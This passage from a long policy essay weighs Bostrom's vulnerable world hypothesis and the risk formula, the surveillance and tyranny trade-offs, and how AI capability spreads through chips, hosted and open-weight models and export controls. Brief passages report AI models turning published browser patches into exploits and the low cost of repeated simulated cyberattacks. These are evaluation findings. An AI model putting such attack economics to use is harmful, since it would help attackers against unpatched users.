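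The third step is the hardest to apply to real technologies. It holds for easy nukes because Bostrom stipulates that the ingredients are everywhere. For biology he suggests narrower measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. Where a choke point like this exists, governments can watch suppliers and laboratories instead of the whole population.

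### One chance in a million

The second step depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose that *N* people or organisations are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same independent probability *p* of doing so in a given year. The chance that any one of them refrains is 1 − *p*, and the chance that they all refrain is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

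*1 − (1 − p)^N*

The table sets *p* at one in a million and starts with nine actors, the number of nuclear-armed states.

| Actors able to do it (*N*) | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance in a century | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0009% | 0.09% | About 77,000 years |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 63% | About 69 years |
| 10 million | 99.995% | Almost 100% | About 25 days |

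Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation could survive. He counted about 180,000 people who had published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each of them were able to end civilisation and had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, there would be an even chance of it happening within four years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) considers the objection that such an attack would also require a lot of money. If this left only 2,755 capable actors, the period would rise to 251 years.

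### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all actors as equally able and equally dangerous, so these figures are not forecasts. Sotos says *N* should include only those who can both make a weapon and deliver it, and he accepts that far fewer than 180,000 people actually engineer organisms. If an attack takes a team, *N* is the number of teams.

Motives vary even more than skill. If ten people out of ten million are certain to attack in a given year and the rest never would, the average probability *p* is still one in a million. The risk therefore depends on whether the few who want to attack are among those who can. The long training required probably excludes many of them, since few people would study virology for ten years to kill strangers, but the FBI's case against Bruce Ivins suggests that it does not exclude everyone. As a technology becomes easier to use, it becomes available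 to people who have never been through a university or an employer's checks, so *p* may rise along with *N*.

A one-in-a-million annual chance of starting a catastrophe may be far too low an estimate for states. Bostrom notes that President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, although some scholars think the risk was always very small. If each of nine governments had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a catastrophic war each year, the total risk would be 0.9 per cent a year, almost as high as the risk from 10,000 individuals who each had a one-in-a-million chance. The people able to start a war can also outnumber the governments. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, the coup's leaders held all three of the country's nuclear briefcases.

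The assumption of independence matters most when we are unsure whether a technology is dangerous. Suppose it is equally likely that ten million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, or that the weapon doesn't work. The average *p* is then one in two million, and the formula gives a yearly risk of 99.3 per cent. The true risk is about 50 per cent, because a catastrophe is almost certain if the weapon works and impossible if it doesn't. Sotos thinks that letting *p* vary around its average can only make survival less likely. This is true of differences between people, but not of uncertainty that applies to all of them at once. Attacks can also encourage imitators, which makes several in quick succession more likely than the formula implies.

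Technologies also differ in how much damage a single use can do. Someone with one atomic bomb could destroy a city but not civilisation, and Bostrom's scenario is so dangerous only because hundreds of people might each do the same. He thinks civilisation could probably withstand a small nuclear bomb that took five semi-skilled people a year to make. If the same effort could produce a pathogen able to kill billions, one successful team would be enough to devastate civilisation.

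The formula also has no separate term for defence. Sotos treats a good defence as a reduction in *N*, because it leaves fewer people able to succeed. But he points out that a vaccine helps only if someone can develop, test, manufacture and distribute it before the disease takes hold. People would also change their behaviour after a first attack, if they survived it.

### Joy's proposal to give up research

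In 2000, Bill Joy proposed keeping such weapons from becoming possible through "relinquishment", which meant giving up research into technologies that are too dangerous, and with it some kinds of knowledge. He considered defences against engineered organisms and tiny self-replicating machines, but thought they would arrive too late and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the original threat.

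Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. These weapons had taken enormous effort to create, but hostile states or terrorists could then have copied them easily, so the United States was safer not developing them. This reasoning applies well to anything hard to invent and easy to copy. Joy also cited the Biological Weapons Convention, a much weaker precedent because the Soviet Union signed it and kept developing biological weapons.

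Joy expected enforcement to require checks like those for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", and to meet strong resistance over the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. His alternative would therefore still involve surveillance, mostly of laboratories and companies.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He accepted that the dangers were real but argued that a broad ban would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have "a monopoly on deadly expertise". It would also, he said, deprive patients of treatments for cancer and other diseases, and society of the knowledge it needed for defence. He thought a ban on a field such as nanotechnology was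 unworkable anyway, because the field grows out of many separate projects to make things smaller.

Kurzweil's example of a successful defence was the one against computer viruses, which he said did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. The example is not very reassuring for biology, because a computer, unlike a person, can be restored from a backup, and a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day.

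The two men disagreed mainly about how much to give up. Kurzweil supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Bostrom takes a similar position. He thinks stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, but he advises against some work, such as laser enrichment, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build. He would rather slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that defences arrive first.

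Narrow bans avoid most of Kurzweil's objections. The American government has refused since July to fund research on mirror life, which does patients very little harm because nobody depends on treatments that use it. But a narrow ban works only if researchers can recognise a danger before they create it.

### Domination by a few

If ten million people each had a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, there would be ten attempts a year on average. To cut the yearly risk of a successful attack to 1 per cent, the police would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts. If software wrongly flagged one person in ten thousand each day, officers would have to check about 800,000 innocent people a day to find those ten plots a year.

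An organisation able to do this could also stop a strike, a protest or an opposition party. A capability is easier to regulate when it has fewer holders, but those holders have more power over everyone else, as Orwell warned about the atomic bomb. Joy quotes a passage in which Theodore Kaczynski imagines a "tiny elite" that controls all the large machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. Joy considered Kaczynski a criminal but saw some merit in the passage. The danger from concentrated control remains even if no terrorist ever obtains the technology.

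Mass surveillance used to require many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff, in addition to unpaid informers, to watch a population of about 16 million. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. A government that needs fewer officers also has fewer people who might refuse an order. The paper also describes how predictive policing lets governments act against opponents in advance. It adds that companies sell these tools internationally and that police in the United States have used predictive systems too.

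Bostrom acknowledges much of this danger. He writes that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He calls a surveillance system that governments build but leave mostly switched off "turnkey totalitarianism". To make abuse harder, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use and letting officials see only the information they need. But he also says that if the only goal is to prevent devastation, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose a solution on everyone else.

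One attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the risk grows with the number of people who have the weapon, whereas worldwide tyranny requires every independent government to be tyrannical at once. If each of three governments independently has a 10 per cent chance of becoming tyrannical, the chance that all three do is 0.1 per cent. If a single world government has the same chance, the risk of worldwide tyranny is 10 per cent. Real governments influence one another, so the difference would be smaller, but merging them to prevent misuse of a weapon makes tyranny harder to escape.

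### Critics and replies

Some critics attack a stronger claim than Bostrom makes. Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022) criticizes his "plan" as a supposed cure for everything, and a commenter replied that Bostrom discusses the dangers of surveillance. The reply is fair, but it is understandable that some readers take the paper as advocacy. Bostrom says he has written "almost nothing about the potential downsides", and he ends by urging anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental change may be the only general protection.

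The economist Robin Hanson objects to this imbalance in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He argues that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. He also doubts that extreme but unlikely cases are a good basis for policy, since one side can imagine a bomb made from glass and a battery and the other can imagine an equally extreme case, a government that nobody could ever remove. Bostrom's best answer is that if a dangerous discovery would leave only days to respond, waiting for proof amounts to deciding not to prepare. But a tyranny would also be hard to undo once people had proof of it.

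Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that measures taken in the name of all humanity would in practice come from a "global security elite" and extend the existing hierarchy among states. The history of nuclear controls lends this some support, since the five recognised nuclear powers have enforced restrictions on other countries while keeping their own weapons. Their criticism is a good reason to distrust whoever runs the system, but it does not provide another way to stop an attack if easy nukes turned out to be possible.

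In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković adds two ideas to Bostrom's proposals. The first is to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments can avoid the dangerous ones instead of policing everyone afterwards. Such a map could also show an attacker where to look. Second, he argues that the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy everything, is not a fixed group, because totalitarian regimes create more of them. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death.

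Ćirković's argument is plausible, though a novel is weak evidence for it. In the formula, surveillance reduces the number of people able to carry out an attack, but oppressive surveillance may increase the probability that each of them wants to. If the police stopped 99% of attempts, the number of attempts would have to rise a hundredfold to cancel the benefit. If they stopped only half, a doubling would be enough, so a mediocre surveillance system could take away people's freedom without making them any safer.

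Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers would lower the risk from cheap weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because we do not know even roughly how destructive such a weapon would be. If one attacker could kill everyone, halving a group of thousands would make almost no difference. But where few people could carry out an attack, halving the number of attackers roughly halves the risk.

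Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, looks for a form of surveillance that would protect liberty. He observes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans, yet has done him little harm. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no competition, so he thinks there is plenty of room to design better ones. Governments may not show the same restraint as Apple. Apple's customers can leave and courts can overrule it, whereas a system that must catch every attacker could not let anyone opt out. Nielsen also worries that such technical solutions shift power to the people who build the technology.

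### What the record of attacks can tell us

Hanson says he has never seen figures showing that small groups are becoming deadlier. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, who studied the destructive power of weapons over history and wrote, "I have not found any strong trend in small actor damage." He also quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person could kill no more people than one person could 2,000 years earlier. Kelly's claim goes too far, since a co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015 killed 149 other people. But fire is one of the oldest weapons, and in 2003 a man in Daegu, South Korea, killed 192 people by setting fire to an underground train.

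We can roughly estimate *p* from attacks that used means people already have. Investigators have attributed at least three airliner crashes since 1990 to a pilot's deliberate act, and several others are suspected cases. If about 200,000 pilots have flown airliners each year since then, that makes some seven million pilot-years. The confirmed cases alone give a rate of roughly one in two million a year, and adding the suspected ones makes it perhaps one in a million. The rate for drivers is much lower, at around one in a billion a year, because more than a billion people drive and attackers have used vehicles to kill ten or more people about once a year in the past decade.

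If ten million people were capable of causing a catastrophe, the pilots' rate would make one almost certain within a year, while the drivers' rate would put the yearly risk at about 1 per cent. Neither group is a good model for people with a weapon of mass destruction. Airlines screen their pilots, and some of those who crashed may have mainly wanted to die. Drivers who want to kill many people know that a car is a poor way to do it, and some might use a better weapon if they had one. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2022), an essay by Brewer, adds that few people want a global catastrophe. Most murderers, including most terrorists, want particular people to die or a particular cause to win.

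The absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When an event has never happened in *n* trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability is below about 3/*n*. Even if all 180,000 of Sotos's geneticists had been able to end civilisation for the past ten years, 1.8 million person-years without a catastrophe would not rule out a yearly chance of one in 600,000 per geneticist. If most of them never had the capability, the evidence is weaker still.

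Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all future technologies. Evidence about a particular technology is easier to find. Bostrom's case would be stronger if people without special training could complete every step of making a mass-casualty weapon, if no supplier could stop them, and if defences kept arriving too late. More frequent attempts by small groups would also strengthen it, even if they failed, as Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack did. The case would be weaker if the number of capable people grew for decades without more attempts, or if screening and better vaccines reduced the danger without surveillance of the whole population. Reliable counts of failed and abandoned plots would help most, because they could reveal a trend before anyone succeeded, but police and intelligence agencies keep many of those records secret.

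## How AI capability is distributed

Bostrom's case for mass surveillance concerns weapons that no supplier could keep people from getting. AI depends on very few suppliers at some stages and on none at others. Only one company sells the most advanced chip-making machines, but anyone can download a model about as capable as the best one on sale three months ago.

### Eight layers of supply

The table covers the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the people who run models. The supplier counts are approximate and include only companies near the top of their field.

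| Layer | Serious suppliers | Cost of entry | Ease of copying | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | One for the most advanced type | Billions of dollars and decades of work | Very hard | A few dozen huge machines a year, with known buyers |
| Chip fabrication | Three, with one far ahead | $20 billion or more for a factory | Very hard | Large fixed plants |
| Accelerators (AI chips) | About five designers | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a design | Hard without a factory to make them | Sales, but not always where the chips end up |
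| Training clusters | About ten companies | Tens of billions of dollars for the largest | As costly as the original | Buildings and power supply, but not what the chips compute |
| Frontier developers | Three leaders, and perhaps ten close behind | Tens of millions of dollars to follow, billions to lead | Methods spread through papers and departing staff | Released models, but not always internal ones |
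| Hosted access | The leading developers and their cloud partners; many hosts for open models | A few dollars | Users can copy the answers but not the model | The host can see every request |
| Published weights | About six developers, mostly Chinese | Nothing to download | Perfect and almost free | The release, but not later copies |
| Adapting or running a model | Anyone with suitable hardware | A gaming computer for small models; rented servers for the largest | Easy | Very little on private hardware |

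Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it, for about $200 million or more each. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype by late 2025, but it had not yet made a working chip. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes AI chips on an older type of machine, with more waste and in smaller numbers. ASML's monopoly is therefore a choke point, though chipmakers can work around it slowly and at high expense.

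Accelerators are the chips that do most of the calculation in training and running AI models. Nvidia sells the most, and AMD, Google and Amazon design their own. All four rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make their best chips, so a buyer who switches between these brands still depends on the same manufacturer. The main exception is Huawei, which uses the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Accelerators are small and easy to resell, and smugglers have taken many to China despite American export rules.

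A large training cluster is much harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the largest known cluster, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. Companies need about two years to build a site that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes.

Becoming an AI developer costs much less for a company willing to stay slightly behind the leading models. Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though it calls this figure speculative. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the training run would have cost about $90 million. By the same calculation, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, would have cost about $8 million. These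 estimates exclude salaries, data, experiments and failed runs, which can easily cost more than the final run.

Publishing a model removes most of these barriers at once, but users still need hardware to run it. Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, about the combined memory of 19 H100s. A small company could rent that many, but few hobbyists could afford to buy them. Smaller models soon catch up, however. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in August 2025 models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from at most a year earlier.

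Downloading a model gives someone its current abilities but not the means to make a better one. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of how its training data was put together. The centrifuge designs stolen from Urenco, by contrast, gave Pakistan the know-how but not a working plant.

### Cheaper training helps everyone, including the leaders

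AI would spread even if nobody published a model, because it gets cheaper to train one to a given level. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer spends *i* dollars on compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations *b* this buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance *p* those operations produce:

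*b = h(i)* and *p = a(b)*, so *p = a(h(i))*

Both functions improve over time. Engineers make chips that do more per dollar, and researchers find methods that need fewer operations. This has two effects:

- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it.
- **Performance effect:** a given amount of money buys higher performance, so every actor can go further than before.

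If a large, a medium and a small investor in AI all benefit equally from better chips and methods, the large investor reaches each new capability first. The others reach it later, but by then the large investor has moved on to capabilities they can't yet afford. A capability can therefore become common while the same few companies remain the most advanced, and dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in the models of the biggest spenders.

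The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending on that task gains almost nothing. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, a small advantage can be worth a great deal. Pilz and colleagues also expect real leaders to do better than the simple version of their model implies, because leaders raise their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret.

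Money only partly determines who leads. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. Both compute estimates are speculative, but only a very large error would reverse the comparison. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a large training run also takes talented engineers.

### A $100 million training run

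The historical examples in the paper suggest that the cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 to train in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, another company said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which would mean the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

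If efficiency triples every year, a result that costs $100 million today will cost about $1.2 million in four years ($100 million ÷ 3<sup>4</sup>).

More recent measurements give a slightly lower rate. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times per year. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49 times per year, which brings the combined rate to about 2.8 times per year.

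| Years later | Cost of the same result, if efficiency triples yearly | Cost at 2.8-fold a year | What a new $100 million run would have cost at the start, at 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $36 million | $280 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $13 million | $790 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $4.5 million | $2.2 billion |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $1.6 million | $6.2 billion |

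The third column shows the access effect and the last shows the performance effect. A leader would raise its spending above $100 million, though. Frontier training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate the leader's training run would cost $15 billion after four years, 150 times as much as that of a rival still spending $100 million.

The rate of 2.8 is uncertain. Patel and Han's largest runs used less than a millionth of GPT-5's estimated compute, and gains at that scale may not carry over to large models. The runs also covered only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They left out reinforcement learning, which developers use afterward to improve the model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.

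Some followers have caught up much faster than this rate implies. In Epoch AI's data, the May 2025 version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about an eighth of the training compute of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and achieved the same score. Three months of general progress can't explain a gain that large. DeepSeek may have been unusually efficient, or it may have saved work by learning from what others had done.

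Even so, anyone who wants a capability will usually get it sooner by downloading a model than by waiting until they can afford to train one. If the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls 2.8-fold a year, it takes about four and a half years to drop from $100 million to $1 million. Companies have recently published models of similar ability within months of the first.

### Policies for the frontier and for a fixed capability

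In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target concerns the most advanced models at any given time. For example, a government might want to know how fast AI is improving, or limit how many countries can train the best models. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid or make a dangerous virus.

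A policy aimed at the frontier can rely on scarcity because the frontier keeps moving to larger clusters, and only a few companies can afford each year's biggest training run. If a policy instead targets a fixed capability, it can rely on scarcity only at first. The capability may need one of the world's largest clusters when it first appears, but it becomes cheaper to reach every year and remains just as dangerous.

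Toner therefore thinks chip controls can realistically limit the number of world-class clusters, which may contain hundreds of thousands of accelerators, but can't stop someone from putting eight in a basement. To explain the difference from nuclear weapons, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She would rather use the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences.

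Nuclear technology differs less from AI than Toner suggests. A bomb still needs kilograms of fissile material, but Kemp's work on centrifuges indicates that this material has become much cheaper to make since the 1960s. The main difference is how fast costs fall. Governments have had decades to adapt their controls on enrichment, while the cost of an AI capability can fall by more than 90 per cent in three years.

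Hacking depends more than biological weapons do on the tools defenders have, though Toner treats both as fixed capabilities. If software companies use the newest models to find and repair flaws, an older model has fewer left to exploit, but the repairs don't help until users install them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. People's immune systems improve much more slowly than software, so help with making a known virus remains dangerous for longer.

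### How far behind open-weight models are

Most measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models are retrospective. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

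The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The gap has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone publishes a better model. A gap measured on release day will therefore usually be smaller than the average over several months that Epoch AI calculates from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single scale.

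Other researchers measure particular skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, compared models on 70 short security tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI limited to security. Mozilla used METR's estimates of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of subjects.

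| Source and date | Open-weight models | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available, on average | General ability | 3 |
| CAISI, tested April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several subjects | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, on average | General ability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Computer security | 4 to 7 |
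| Mozilla, September 2026 | Best available | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Computer security | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 |

The results differ partly because the gap depends on the task. In July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had outranked the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, a frontier model only weeks before, in a general chatbot ranking. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest closed models at computer security. Scores on public tests can also overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it on similar questions. A test of the relevant skill is a better guide to a particular danger than a general index.

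A gap in months also differs from a gap in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. The gap in ability is roughly the delay multiplied by the speed of progress. If the frontier advances at its recent average of 14 ECI points a year, a four-month delay corresponds to about five points. If the pace doubled, the same delay would correspond to about nine.

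Policies for a fixed level of capability depend mainly on how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, because this delay suggests how soon a danger will become widely available. But AISI's result describes past delays, and AISI notes that it does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

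It is difficult to predict when the gap will close. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, by Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, discussed a chart of the gap that was circulating on Twitter. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was three months behind by Raschka's measurement.

According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open-weight models can manage has been doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But open-weight models can improve quickly by repeating what others have already done, and they lose that advantage as they reach the frontier.

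### Whether the gap is widening

Epoch AI's average rose from 3 months to 4 between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's estimate for computer security fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Neither change is large enough to establish a trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) compare models across several eras of AI in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* and think usefulness has changed more than the scores suggest. In their view, hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models popular.

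Capital spending favours the leaders. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice what Colossus 2 has now. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a growing gap in spending widens the gap in performance. DeepSeek and Moonshot have partly made up for lower spending with greater efficiency, but it is unclear how much longer they can.

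The gap is larger than any of these measurements show, because they leave out unreleased models. OpenAI disclosed one such model in November when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the internal model is well ahead of GPT-6.2, which had improved greatly on GPT-5.2.

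*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the same data, found a sharp break in February 2026. Loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022, then began falling by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the developers of open-weight models have not sped up as much, their models are falling further behind.

The new rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Catching up in this way would produce the same break in the data, but only once. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has since released a loss curve for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), so outsiders can now look at more than one company.

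Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. The ECI and another capability index show no break to match the one in loss, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish report on a follow-up note from METR. METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, so nobody outside the company can run the same test on an open-weight model for a direct comparison.

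Low prices help open-weight models spread even if they remain less capable than the leading models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the cost of one attempt with Claude. Repeated attempts help only with tasks that the model sometimes completes.

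Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is the most direct way to narrow the gap. It lets a developer learn from a stronger hosted model without paying for the research behind it. Microsoft AI (2026), which trained its own reasoning model from scratch, accepts that distillation is faster but says the result is harder to steer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest security tasks. A distilled model may learn to imitate the original's answers without learning to solve problems those answers did not cover. Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so a company can make it much harder for others to catch up this way by keeping its best model for internal use.

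## Regulating AI through chips and hosted models

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. Before then, a government can regulate the chips that developers need for training and the servers through which customers use the finished model. Few companies supply either, so both could work as choke points, and the United States used them that way in 2026.

### Chips compared with uranium and plutonium

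Supporters of chip controls often compare chips with fissile material. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, mostly reject nuclear analogies for AI but accept this one. Chips and fissile material are both indispensable, and few actors have enough of either, but they differ a great deal in other properties.

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Inspectors weigh and sample it, with some error | Separate units with serial numbers, so a count can be exact |
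| Production | Enrichment or reprocessing plants, in 15 countries | Factories costing $20 billion or more, run by three companies |
| Reuse | A bomb uses it up | One chip can help train many models |
| Ageing | Lasts for thousands of years | Falls behind newer chips within a few years |
| Use from a distance | Impossible | Anyone can rent chips over the internet |
| Civilian demand | Mostly nuclear power and research | Almost every industry |
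| Making another copy | Every new bomb needs more | Copying a model needs no chips, and running it needs far fewer than training did |

Chips are easier to track than plutonium because they can be counted one by one. Measurement error at a reprocessing plant like Rokkasho could hide enough plutonium for more than thirty bombs, whereas a count would show whether any chips were missing from a warehouse that should hold 10,000. But no agency keeps an inventory of chips. The manufacturer knows who bought them from it, but may not know where they are after a resale or two.

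A smuggled chip can do more damage because it is reusable. It can work on one model after another until it breaks or is no longer worth the electricity. Ageing partly offsets this. If chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, an old chip loses half its value relative to new ones in about 21 months, whereas plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its atoms. Cutting off new chips therefore weakens a rival's position fairly soon, but the government has to keep the controls in place and update them for every new generation.

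The greatest difficulty is civilian demand. Klyman and Piliero point out that a country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, but that peaceful AI can't be distinguished from harmful AI in a comparable way. They overstate the contrast a little, since Japan separates plutonium for civilian fuel, but chips are far more integrated into the economy than plutonium is.

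### What critics of the comparison say

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. On this view, chips do not meet that condition because smugglers move them, Chinese companies are learning to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The essay also suggests that chips might matter less if larger training runs stopped producing enough improvement to justify them, though progress since then gives this little support.

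Its other main argument is that the value of AI rises gradually with performance, whereas a state either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position. This is true, but it helps the case for chip controls as much as it hurts it. A nuclear embargo has failed if it lets through enough plutonium for a few bombs, while a chip embargo that lets through half the chips a rival wants still denies it half the computing power it sought.

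Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, worries about how the comparison affects American policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and the energy secretary has since called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons also notes that a nuclear weapon does damage when a government launches it, while a model released by an AI company does harm later, when people misuse it.

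The comparison between chips and fissile material still holds in a narrower case, what Toner calls frontier targets, because training a leading model takes a great many of the newest chips.

### American chip controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips that fell within the limits, and BIS tightened the rules a year later to cover those too.

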